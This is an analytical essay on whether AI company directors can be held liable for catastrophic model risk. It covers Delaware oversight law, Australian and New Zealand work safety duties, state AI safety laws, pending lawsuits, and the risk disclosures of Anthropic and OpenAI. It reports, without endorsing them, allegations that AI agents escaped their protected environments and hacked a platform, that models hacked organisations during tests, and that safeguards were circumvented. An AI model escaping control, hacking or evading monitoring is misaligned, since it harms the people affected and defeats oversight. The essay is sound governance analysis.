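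The most important open question for AI in Delaware law is whether an AI company's directors would breach their duty of oversight by ignoring a known danger that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, if no law stopped them from releasing it.

On the stricter reading, it would not. Judges often say they cannot tell, after a disaster, whether a board weighed a business risk correctly, whereas a director has no discretion to break the law. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Another worry is that if a judge could call every badly managed danger bad faith, the exculpation clauses in charters, which protect careless directors, would mean very little.

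The case of Massey Energy, a coal company, shows what counts as a clear breach. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a Delaware judge thought its directors could be liable because the company had knowingly broken mine safety laws to save money. The court still dismissed the shareholders' claims in 2017 because a merger had ended their right to sue.

The broader reading relies on how Delaware judges describe the duty. Strine wrote that directors must monitor a company's "operational viability, legal compliance, and financial performance", which covers much more than obeying the law. In the McDonald's ruling on the directors, Laster wrote that fiduciaries who "consciously ignore evidence" of present or future harm to the company cannot be acting loyally. In 2026 Zurn looked for signs of "ongoing violations of law or a risk of serious corporate trauma". If that "or" is read literally,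 a known danger to life that also threatens the company could be enough even without a violation of law.

Glasscock noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which a court might. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, argues that AI could plausibly present such a case because some of its risks are so extreme.

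The broader reading has some support in the judges' words, but the results so far favour the stricter one.

| Company and ruling | What went wrong | Credible claim that the company broke the law? | Oversight claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmSouth, 2006 | Money-laundering controls failed | Yes | Dismissed |
| Citigroup, 2009 | Billions lost on subprime mortgages | No | Dismissed |
| Blue Bell, 2019 | Listeria killed three people | Yes | Allowed to proceed |
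| Clovis Oncology, 2019 | Regulatory failures over its main drug | Yes | Allowed to proceed |
| AmerisourceBergen, 2020 | Illegal repackaging of cancer drugs | Yes | Allowed to proceed |
| Boeing, 2021 | Two crashes killed 346 people | Yes | Allowed to proceed |
| Marriott, 2021 | Hackers breached its systems | No | Dismissed |
| SolarWinds, 2022 | Hackers attacked its customers | No | Dismissed |
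| Boeing, 2026 | A door plug blew off in flight | Yes | Dismissed |

All the claims that went ahead involved an alleged breach of law, but some claims involving one were dismissed. There are few cases, though, and none of the dismissed claims without a breach involved deaths. A judge facing thousands of victims and a board that had refused to look at the evidence might take the broader view.

Even then, the directors would be liable only if they had ignored the danger, and those who avoided learning about it would be the most exposed. It would be hard to call a board disloyal if it had studied the evidence, discussed it and honestly concluded that releasing the model was in the company's interests, however terrible the result.

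The cause of the disaster would also matter. Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders is connected closely enough to the board's conduct to make directors liable, and the same doubt would apply if a terrorist misused a model. A model that escaped its developer's control would be more like Blue Bell's ice cream or Boeing's software, because the company's own product would have caused the harm.

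Shareholders could avoid the question by showing that the company had broken an AI safety law, such as California's SB 53. The Stanford post advises companies' lawyers to present the safety of self-improving AI to boards as a matter of safety and legal compliance rather than as a business risk. It concedes that no court has yet called such a system's safety mission critical. A board that receives this advice will find it harder to argue later that the danger was merely a business risk.

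### A narrower path since 2025

After the Blue Bell ruling, judges let more oversight claims past the first stage. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes the 2026 Boeing ruling as a partial return to the older, stricter approach to these claims. It also describes the facts as unusual, because Boeing's board had spent years overhauling safety after the two crashes.

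Legislators have also made these claims harder to bring. In March 2025, after several well-known companies had left the state or threatened to, Delaware amended its corporate statute through Senate Bill 21, which limits the internal records that shareholders can demand before they sue. Much of the bill protects deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest, and has little to do with oversight.

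Those records decide many oversight cases, because shareholders must give specific facts before a court lets them question anyone under oath. Blue Bell's shareholder used them to show what the directors had never discussed. Under the amended law, shareholders can still normally obtain minutes and formal board papers, so they could still build a case like Blue Bell's. Emails are much harder to get, because a shareholder must now prove a compelling need for them to a high standard. In the 2021 Boeing case, Muilenburg's emails to the directors were important evidence. If an AI company's managers emailed directors about a dangerous test result but never put it in a board paper, shareholders might struggle to obtain those emails.

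Texas has gone further in limiting who can sue. Its Senate Bill 29, signed in May 2025, lets public companies incorporated there set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, that shareholders must hold to bring a derivative claim. Tesla, which had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas the year before, adopted the 3% minimum almost immediately. The two public pension funds that led the 2021 Boeing case together held about 0.2% of the company, so under a 3% minimum they could not have brought it unless much larger shareholders had joined them.

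Delaware has no minimum shareholding for derivative claims. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation in its share sale, and 3% of that would be $42 billion. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to reincorporate in Texas to use the Texas rule, and reincorporating would normally require a shareholder vote.

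## Workplace safety law: a personal duty that protects outsiders

The people killed by Blue Bell's ice cream or Boeing's aircraft had no part in the shareholders' lawsuits against the directors. Workplace safety law in Australia and New Zealand, by contrast, gives every director and senior executive a personal duty to check that the business is protecting the people it puts in danger, and a court can convict an officer who was merely careless.

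### What section 27 requires

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act is a template with no legal effect of its own, but the Commonwealth and every state and territory except Victoria have enacted a version of it. Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Bill* (2022) puts the main duty on whoever conducts a business, which usually means a company. As far as is reasonably practicable, the company must protect its workers and ensure that its work does not put the health and safety of "other persons" at risk, including neighbours and passers-by.

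Section 27 adds a separate duty for the company's officers, who must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company complies. The definition of an officer comes from the Corporations Act, as Safe Work Australia's *The Health and Safety Duty of an Officer* explains, so it includes non-executive directors as well as the most senior managers. Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to:

1. acquire knowledge of work health and safety and keep it up to date;
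2. understand the company's operations and the hazards that come with them;
3. ensure that the company has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to remove or reduce the risks;
4. ensure that it has a way to receive information about incidents and hazards and respond in time;
5. ensure that it has, and follows, processes for meeting its legal duties;
6. verify that the company is providing and using all these resources and processes.

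The sixth step requires more of a director than company law usually does. Star's outside directors won largely because managers had told them too little to arouse suspicion. Under section 27, an officer must also take reasonable steps to find out whether the precautions described in the board papers exist and work.

Safety law also weighs risk differently. According to AICD's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, a company decides what is reasonably practicable by first assessing the danger and the available ways to reduce it, and then the cost, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". Unlike Justice Lee's test in the Star case, this test counts harm to people, and its listed factors do not include the profit from a dangerous activity.

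An officer who fails in the duty commits a crime, and the penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence. AICD's *Work health and safety* warns directors that the penalties can include imprisonment, which is reserved for the worst cases. Carelessness normally leads to a fine.

### The chief executive of the Port of Auckland

The fullest account of how such a duty applies in a large company comes from New Zealand. Its parliament based the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 on the Australian model, including the six steps, after an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men.

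In the early hours of 30 August 2020, Pala'amo Kalati, a 31-year-old stevedore, was securing containers on a ship at the Port of Auckland. The port's rules required workers to stay at least three container widths, about seven metres, from a working crane. A foreman who knew the rule let Kalati and a colleague work in the bay next to the crane. The crane lifted two containers with a third still attached at one corner, and the third fell and killed Kalati.

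The port company pleaded guilty to safety offences. The regulator, Maritime New Zealand, also prosecuted Tony Gibson, who had been chief executive since 2011. After a seven-week trial without a jury, Bonnar (2024), in *Maritime New Zealand v Gibson*, found him guilty of failing to exercise due diligence. According to Maritime NZ's *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025), he was the first officer of a large company to be convicted of this breach in New Zealand.

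The charge covered only two of the six steps, for one hazard in one part of the port. Prosecutors had to prove that Gibson had not taken reasonable steps to put effective exclusion zones around cranes and to verify that workers kept to them. They did not have to prove that he meant to break the law or was reckless.

Gault (2026), in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, dismissed Gibson's appeal on 31 March 2026. The judge accepted that Gibson did not know that stevedores on the night shift were breaking the three-container rule, and that he had not deliberately avoided finding out. But he had several reasons to check:

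- After the driver of a container carrier died in 2018, Gibson was on notice that the port had trouble monitoring how people really worked, as opposed to how its procedures told them to work.
- In March 2019 the board received a report on handling loads whose table of incidents was, by its own admission, probably incomplete because staff did not report everything.
- The port's assessments of its most serious risks were inadequate and running late.
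- A manager had twice proposed reorganising the stevedores into crews, each with its own coach, which would have made the night shift easier to observe. Senior managers turned him down both times, and Gibson must have known about the second proposal.

Gault concluded that a reasonable chief executive would have asked for better measures of whether the night shift followed the rule. Gibson should also have pursued safeguards that did not depend on workers' behaviour. The port introduced some of these soon after Kalati's death, which suggested they had been available all along.

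Gibson had done a lot for safety. He had expanded the safety team, run about 30 staff workshops a year, introduced platforms that made it safer to unlock containers, and never restricted spending on safety. The former chair of the board testified that he ranked in the top quarter of the many chief executives she had worked with. Gault thought the prosecutors had overstated their criticism of Gibson. But good conduct in most areas did not excuse an unreasonable omission in another.

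The defence's best argument was about gaps in the evidence. Prosecutors called none of the ten managers who reported directly to Gibson, never obtained the port's database of safety observations, and did not show what the heads of other ports were doing. Their main expert worked from documents. Gault agreed that the practice of comparable officers is relevant and that the trial judge had discounted it too readily, but did not treat it as decisive because a whole industry's standards can be too low. An officer can therefore do as much as his peers and still be convicted, largely on an expert's opinion of what he should have done.

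Officers may still rely on managers and advisers when that is reasonable. Gault discussed two Australian cases from 2024 in which courts acquitted officers who had relied on the people responsible for safety, and saw no conflict between them and Gibson's conviction. Prosecutors did not charge any of the port's directors, although the full board oversaw safety and received regular reports on it. As in the Star case, the person held liable was an executive. It remains unclear how much the duty requires of an outside director.

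The court fined Gibson NZ$130,000, out of a maximum of NZ$300,000, and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 towards the regulator's costs. Gault thought that the trial judge had somewhat overstated Gibson's culpability but left both sums unchanged. Gibson does not appear to have appealed further.

### Parliament narrows the duty

New Zealand amended the Act in July 2026, and most changes take effect on 1 April 2027. *Health and safety reform becomes law*, a note by the law firm Simpson Grierson, links the changes for officers to Gibson's conviction. An officer's duty will cover only the work of governing the business, not any operational job the same person does. The six steps, which were examples of due diligence, will become its complete definition.

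Gibson's lawyers had argued that the law required only reasonable steps "in a governance role". Gault found no clear line between governing and managing in a chief executive's job, and parliament has now tried to draw one. It is hard to say whether the new law would have protected Gibson from liability. WorkSafe, the main safety regulator, says in its summary *Understanding the changes to health and safety law* that officers will still have to verify that the business uses its safety processes, which Gibson failed to do. Another law firm's note, Anderson Lloyd's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act 2026*, suggests that little may change in practice for directors of large organisations.

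The amendment may not last. The opposition Labour Party promised to repeal it, and New Zealand First, a party in the governing coalition, wants to revisit parts of it. The coalition fell short of a majority in the November election, and the prime minister now needs the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in office, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

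### Safety law and company law compared

| | Company law (section 180(1)) | Safety law (section 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the duty protect? | The company | Workers and anyone else the work puts at risk |
| Must the company have lost money? | Not if ASIC sues, but the company must have faced a foreseeable risk of harm | No, and harm to the company is irrelevant |
| Who brings the case? | ASIC, the company, or shareholders on its behalf | A safety regulator or public prosecutor, in a criminal court |
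| Can insurance pay the penalty? | Often, unless the breach was wilful | No, though it can pay legal costs |

The difference in who is protected matters most for a catastrophe, because a safety prosecutor can rely directly on the danger to the public, without having to frame it as harm to the company. But the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas ASIC only has to show that a breach is more likely than not.

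Victims cannot normally prosecute offences themselves. But under the Australian model law, if the regulator has not prosecuted within a set time, anyone who believes a serious offence has occurred can ask it to do so, and it must explain its decision. Directors of a Delaware company do not have to give victims a similar explanation.

The model law prohibits insurance against its fines, and New Zealand's Act makes any such cover void. Officers can still insure their legal costs, a protection the directors' institute AICD has called critical. But the fines are small. The largest fine Gibson could have faced was less than half of Bekier's penalty in the Star case, and Bekier was also banned from managing companies.

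### Could the duty reach an AI developer?

No court or regulator appears to have applied section 27 to an AI developer over a model that endangered the public, so the argument for doing so is untested. The argument starts from the wording of the Act. A frontier developer conducts a business, and training, testing and releasing a model are all work. If that work puts strangers' lives at risk, they are among the "other persons" the Act protects, and the developer's directors must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company protects them.

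Gibson failed to check that staff followed the port's own rule, and a prosecutor might look for a similar failure at an AI company. Suppose the company had promised to test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and its chief executive had never checked whether staff ran the tests properly. Her position would resemble Gibson's, even if nobody had told her of a problem.

Gibson's case concerned workers, not the public. Courts have sometimes applied similar laws outside industrial settings. In 2007 a London jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under Britain's health and safety law of endangering the public, after officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man, on an Underground train. The defendant was the police force, not an individual officer.

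After the volcanic island of Whakaari erupted in 2019 and killed 22 people, New Zealand prosecutors charged the three brothers who directed the company that licensed tours there. The trial judge dismissed those charges because the regulator had no evidence of what each brother had done. The High Court later quashed the company's own conviction, holding that granting access to the island did not amount to managing or controlling the workplace. A developer that licenses its model to other businesses might similarly argue that it does not manage or control how they use it.

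Jurisdiction is probably the biggest obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, and section 27 applies through the criminal law of separate Australian states and territories. A prosecutor could point to an office in Sydney, or to people in danger in Australia, but would still have to persuade a court that the Act covered the training or testing that created the danger. Courts do not normally enforce another country's criminal fines, so a director who stayed in the United States might never pay. American federal safety law is not a substitute, because its general duty covers only an employer's own employees and it has no equivalent of section 27.

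Causation is easier to prove than in a lawsuit for damages, at least at first. The New Zealand offence requires only that a failure expose "any individual" to a risk of death or serious injury, so nobody has to be hurt. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Gibson's failure caused Kalati's death, only that it made the company's breach materially more likely and exposed stevedores to the danger. In theory, a regulator could prosecute over the reckless release of an AI model before anyone had misused it.

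The regulator would still have to prove that the release increased somebody's risk. The defence would argue that a determined attacker could have found the same help elsewhere, and that the danger came from the attacker's crime, not the company's work. The company's duty also depends on how far it can influence and control the matter. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut users off. It can do neither if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. A prosecutor would answer that the developer had full control when it decided to publish.

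New Zealand's government has discouraged the wide reading. The explanatory note to its *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* says the Act is concerned with safety at work, "not public health or public safety", and is not a "backstop" for other laws. From April 2027, a business that complies with another law managing the same risk will count as having met its general safety duty. If New Zealand passed an AI safety law, a developer that obeyed it might therefore be safe from prosecution under the Act. The note does not bind Australian courts, and the Australian model law still requires businesses to protect "other persons" from risks created by their work.

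The first prosecution over an AI system is more likely to come from an ordinary workplace. If a model controlling machinery at an Australian mine killed a contractor, investigators would look first at the mine's own officers, and then perhaps at the developer. The Act places separate duties on companies that design or supply "plant", meaning machinery and equipment, for use at work. A court would have to decide whether "plant" covers an AI model.

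## How far AI has come along the climate route

Climate change became an issue for Australian boards in fairly orderly steps. Barristers argued in 2016 that directors had to consider it, regulators took up the argument, campaigners sued, and in 2024 parliament passed a reporting law. Catastrophic AI risk has not followed that order. California passed a safety law for frontier developers in 2025, before there was any well-known legal opinion that their directors must consider the risk. Australian regulators have since written to boards about frontier AI, but these were the boards of banks and other financial firms that criminals might use it to attack.

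| Step | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal opinion | Barristers' memorandum in 2016, updated in 2019 and 2021 | None known |
| Regulators | Speeches from 2017, written guidance for boards in 2021 | Letters to financial firms about cyberattacks |
| Disclosure law | Australian climate reports since 2025, with a directors' declaration | Safety frameworks, in California since 2026 and New York from 2027, with no directors' declaration |
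| Claims against directors | ClientEarth v Shell, refused in 2023 | None known over safety, several over copyright |

### The missing opinion

No senior barrister appears to have published an opinion on directors and catastrophic AI risk. Part of the reason is probably that the best-known frontier developers are American, so an opinion on section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act would be relevant to few boards. Hutley and Hartford Davis's opinion on the same Act was relevant to many more, because the Act governs every Australian company and climate change affects many of them. A company may also hold an opinion on AI risk that it has not made public.

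Much of the barristers' 2016 reasoning on climate risk would carry over to AI. They had to argue that climate risk was not "far-fetched or fanciful", and Anthropic's directors could hardly call catastrophe fanciful after warning of it in their own prospectus. A disaster that brought lawsuits or a ban on the model would also harm the company. As with climate, it is harder to say what a careful director must then do.

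The nearest thing to a legal opinion in Australia is *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture the Chief Justice of New South Wales gave at the University of Melbourne on 21 May. He mostly posed questions and declined to answer them because they might come before him in court. His main subject was directors' own use of AI, for example to summarise board papers.

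Bell's briefer remarks on how companies use AI matter more here. In the Star case, Justice Lee had held that directors cannot leave to managers an important matter within the board's own responsibilities. Bell suggested that a company's use of AI in its decisions might now be such a matter, in which case close knowledge of it would be part of the minimum care expected of any director. In a footnote he added that if a company is liable for misusing AI, say by breaching privacy or copyright, its directors may be liable too, which is an application of stepping-stone liability. He also listed work health and safety among the existing laws that can apply when a company adopts AI.

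Bell did not discuss the duties of directors whose company builds a dangerous model. He mentioned Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only as a cybersecurity threat that directors should know about. Like Hayne's remarks on climate in 2019, the lecture is not legally binding. The law firm Lander & Rogers goes a little further in *AI at the board table*, its reading of the lecture. It expects attention to turn to the board whenever AI that a company deploys causes harm. The firm's examples are bias, hallucinations, privacy breaches and flawed decisions, all well short of catastrophe.

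Many articles about "AI and directors' duties" address the separate question of how boards should use AI tools or adopt them in the business. Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, examines what boards should consider when AI displaces employees. Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, asks what Delaware's duty of oversight requires when software does the monitoring, and concludes that the legal standard stays the same. One of his points could still matter to a developer that uses its models to monitor other models. If the software misses a problem, directors cannot have knowingly ignored a warning they never received, but signs that the software is failing can count as red flags.

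The American text closest to the 2016 memorandum is the Stanford Law School post on AI that improves itself. It concerns systems that make lasting changes to their own code or training, get better at doing so with each version, and face little human review. The post argues that boards deploying such systems are already exposed to liability under the duty of oversight, without any new law.

The difficult step is proving bad faith. A company that lets a system rewrite itself without permanent logs or human approval is often saving money, because monitoring is expensive and experts are scarce. The paper argues that this makes the failure deliberate, and so easier to present as bad faith. But the business judgment rule normally protects deliberate decisions about cost, and managers may have made this one without telling the board. The argument is much stronger in a narrower case that the paper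 also describes, where advisers warn directors that a design will make the system impossible to monitor and the directors go ahead without adequate controls.

The post suggests that the first defendant does not have to be an AI company. A mid-sized logistics firm whose routing software rewrites its own code overnight might be a clearer test case than a frontier lab. That seems plausible, although the firm's software is much less likely than a frontier lab's to kill anyone.

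### Regulators wrote to the possible victims

In an open letter of 8 May 2026, ASIC (2026) told financial firms that frontier models were making cyberattacks faster, larger and easier to launch. The regulator called this "not a distant or hypothetical risk". It expected boards to ask the right questions, receive reports on whether defences work, and be able to support their confidence with evidence instead of managers' assurances. It also asked firms to put the letter before their boards. ASIC's media release named Claude Mythos as the kind of model whose misuse it feared.

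In its letter, ASIC presented its expectations as nothing new, as APRA did in its 2021 climate guide, though it said that the environment had changed. Lawyers have drawn the same conclusion as they did about climate. Troup and Townley (2026), in *AI and directors' duties*, write that boards are now on notice, and that a company's failure to strengthen its defences could expose directors under section 180(1). They cite a milder precedent, in which ASIC obtained a A$2.5 million penalty earlier in 2026 over poor cybersecurity at FIIG Securities. The company, not its directors, paid it, for breaching its licence obligations.

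ASIC and APRA followed up in June and July with nine roundtables for more than 600 people. They then published a checklist for boards and executives and urged firms to move from awareness to action (ASIC, *ASIC and APRA warn frontier AI awareness must turn to action*). On climate, more than four years passed between Summerhayes's first speech and APRA's written guide.

But ASIC was treating a frontier model roughly as climate guidance treats a flood, as a hazard that a bank must protect itself against rather than one its regulator is expected to prevent. An earlier ASIC report, which Bell quotes, said that directors' duty of care extends to "the adoption, deployment and use of AI". It did not mention building AI, presumably because ASIC was writing for companies that buy it.

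Even among those companies, AI disclosure is about where climate disclosure was in 2018. In April 2026, Bell's researchers checked the public board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies, and none mentioned the use of generative AI. The stock exchange's governance principles, which addressed climate and other environmental risks in 2019, are being revised, and Bell hoped the new version would cover AI. A group representing pension funds already expects boards to have AI policies.

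### What the AI safety laws require

Legislators have gone further with developers than regulators have. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the California Legislature's digest. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer must update the framework every year, send the state summaries of its risk assessments, and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). The state's attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

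New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a company $1 million and each later one $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and, according to Davis Polk, the state attorney general can enforce parts of it.

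The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models directly. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release and report serious incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union |
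|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations above which a model is covered | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, as a presumption |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |
| Must the board sign off? | No | No | No, but companies that sign the code must assign oversight of the risk |

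None of these laws penalises directors, and none seems to require a board to approve anything. Under the EU code, a company can meet its oversight commitment by assigning the task to a board committee or a suitable independent body. Australia's climate law is stricter on this point because it requires a directors' declaration.

The American penalties are also tiny relative to the size of the companies. A $1 million fine would barely affect Anthropic after its November share sale. The European maximum is much larger, at $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. For directors, though, the state fines matter less than the arguments a breach would let shareholders make in Delaware.

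### How a state law could help a shareholder in Delaware

SolarWinds' shareholders lost partly because the cybersecurity guidance they relied on was not binding law. A developer's own safety policy used to have the same weakness. A company that promised to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, and then skipped the tests, might not have broken any law. SB 53 changed that for large frontier developers, which can be penalised for failing to comply with their own safety frameworks, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

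The law also makes it harder for directors to be unaware of dangers. A large developer must give employees a way to report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, though not with anyone accused in them. This could help either side in a lawsuit. Directors could point to a working system that brought safety problems to them, as Boeing's directors did in 2026. Shareholders could point to a report that the directors received and ignored. If that report appeared in formal board papers, shareholders would have a fair chance of obtaining it before suing.

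A breach of SB 53 would not be enough on its own to make directors liable. The Stanford author advises shareholders to treat it as one fact among several, because failing to file a report with the state does not prove bad faith. In the author's view, a board whose lawyers never explained the law has governed badly, but a board that ignored its lawyers' explanation is also open to a claim of bad faith. Shareholders would also have to connect the breach to a loss much larger than the fine, such as the damages and lost business after a disaster.

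Another weakness is that each company writes its own framework. A future plaintiff can measure a developer against precise tests and limits more easily than against a promise to "consider" risks, which gives developers a reason to be vague. Net zero pledges gave companies a similar reason to say less. SB 53 requires covered developers to publish a framework, but the framework can be vague. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

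### The models below the threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and New York covers the same models (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, and that some of these had still advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed recent gains in capability more to better algorithms than to computing power.

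Anthropic is still covered by the law. One model above the line makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" implies that some Claude models crossed it. California also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model could be covered even if its initial training was below the line. But the framework duty applies only to a developer's frontier models. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations helped somebody make a pathogen after the company had skipped a test its framework described. The company could answer that SB 53 never required a framework for that model. A judge would then have to decide whether breaking a promise about an uncovered model violates the law, and it probably doesn't.

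That gap is serious for shareholders, because a capable model below the threshold leaves them in the same position as SolarWinds' shareholders. The gap will probably widen if algorithms keep improving. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

The European threshold is ten times lower, so the AI Act may cover many models that SB 53 does not. A Delaware judge would probably treat a knowing breach of European law as a breach of law. But nobody seems to have tested this for AI, and in the Shell case an English judge gave little weight to a Dutch court order.

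Federal politics could also remove the state laws, as it already stopped the American climate disclosure rule. Shortly before New York's governor signed RAISE, the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws, with plans for Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding (IAPP, the privacy professionals' association). An executive order cannot overturn a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. If either came without a federal replacement, shareholders would lose the most convenient breach of law on which to base a claim.

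### The lawsuits so far are about copyright

As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have filed a derivative claim over AI safety. The Stanford author wrote that nobody had yet brought an oversight case over self-improving AI. Shareholders have started to sue directors over AI, but for allegedly breaking other laws.

On 24 April 2026 a shareholder sued Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former directors and officers. Another shareholder sued 14 Microsoft directors and officers on 30 June, alleging that they knowingly let the company infringe copyright while developing AI, and that the board received regular reports and approved the key decisions. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' and officers' insurance, describes the Microsoft case and covers the Adobe case in an earlier post.

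The Alphabet claim, *Rosen v. Pichai*, followed on 11 November (Bot Mutiny, *Rosen v. Pichai*, 2026). In it, a shareholder accuses 13 people, including the chief executive Sundar Pichai and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, of an unlawful strategy of training AI on pirated data and collecting people's voiceprints. The shareholder also challenges $169.6 billion of share buybacks, according to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026). Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the complaint accuses the board of ignoring red flags about the company's conduct, and blames that conduct for a "tidal wave of litigation". No court has ruled on these allegations.

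It makes sense that copyright came first, because it is binding law, authors and artists were already suing the companies, and the possible damages are large enough to count as harm to shareholders. Shareholders with a safety complaint mostly lack these advantages. The D&O Diary describes the Microsoft claim as a familiar kind of follow-on suit, in which a case against the company leads to one that blames the board. If that pattern holds, the first safety claim against directors will come after somebody has sued the company over a dangerous model.

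On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the danger, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

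The nonprofits want the court to block further development of frontier AI (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They did not sue any director. Their claim relies on a California statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and they will have to show that they themselves lost money or property, which is hard to do for groups worried about a future disaster. An order to stop building frontier models would be far more drastic than anything ClientEarth asked the English court for.

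Even a narrow win could matter to directors. If the judge found that a developer had handled dangerous models unlawfully, shareholders could cite that ruling as the company's breach and ask what the board had known. Even if the complaint fails, directors who have read it may find it harder to say that nobody had warned them, as Enea's former directors may after ClientEarth's letters. But a warning from an opponent in court is much weaker evidence than a bad test result from the company's own staff.

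## What the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI have put on record

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written at length about the dangers of their own models, in a share prospectus, risk reports, safety policies and undertakings to state officials. A shareholder suing after a disaster would start with these documents, because a director can hardly dispute a warning that her own company published. The documents also show who had the power to stop a release.

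### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, about a third above the offer price, and had slipped to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in the October prospectus dealt with risk. Besides the general warning of catastrophe, Anthropic made admissions about its existing models. ABC News quotes it as saying that "our most capable models have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It added that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic has also said that its models hacked three organisations on their own during tests.

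The Securities Act requires a majority of the board to sign a registration statement, so Anthropic's directors cannot plausibly claim that they had never heard of these dangers. That would settle foreseeability in an Australian court. It would be of little help to a Delaware shareholder, because a red flag has to be evidence that something in particular is going wrong. An airline board's general knowledge that aircraft can crash, for example, would not qualify. The admissions become much more useful to a shareholder who can connect them to a specific model and a test result that reached the board.

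### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic also publishes its own estimates of how dangerous its models are. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from very low to low, although it thought the evidence could still support the older rating.

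METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checks some of this work from outside. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6. In October it reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

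A director could fairly treat this as reassurance. Under the 2026 Boeing ruling, a known weakness is not a red flag if managers are working on it and nobody has told the board that it must act, and a reviewer who agrees that the risk is low is not asking the board to stop anything. But METR's reassurance depends on the models' limits, which Anthropic is working to remove. If the company trained a much more capable model, a director who still relied on the October review would be doing so after the main reason for its conclusion no longer held.

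### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Before each release, an internal team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and Anthropic may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan is sound.

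The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic created to protect its mission, must explicitly approve a risk report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' AI already poses.

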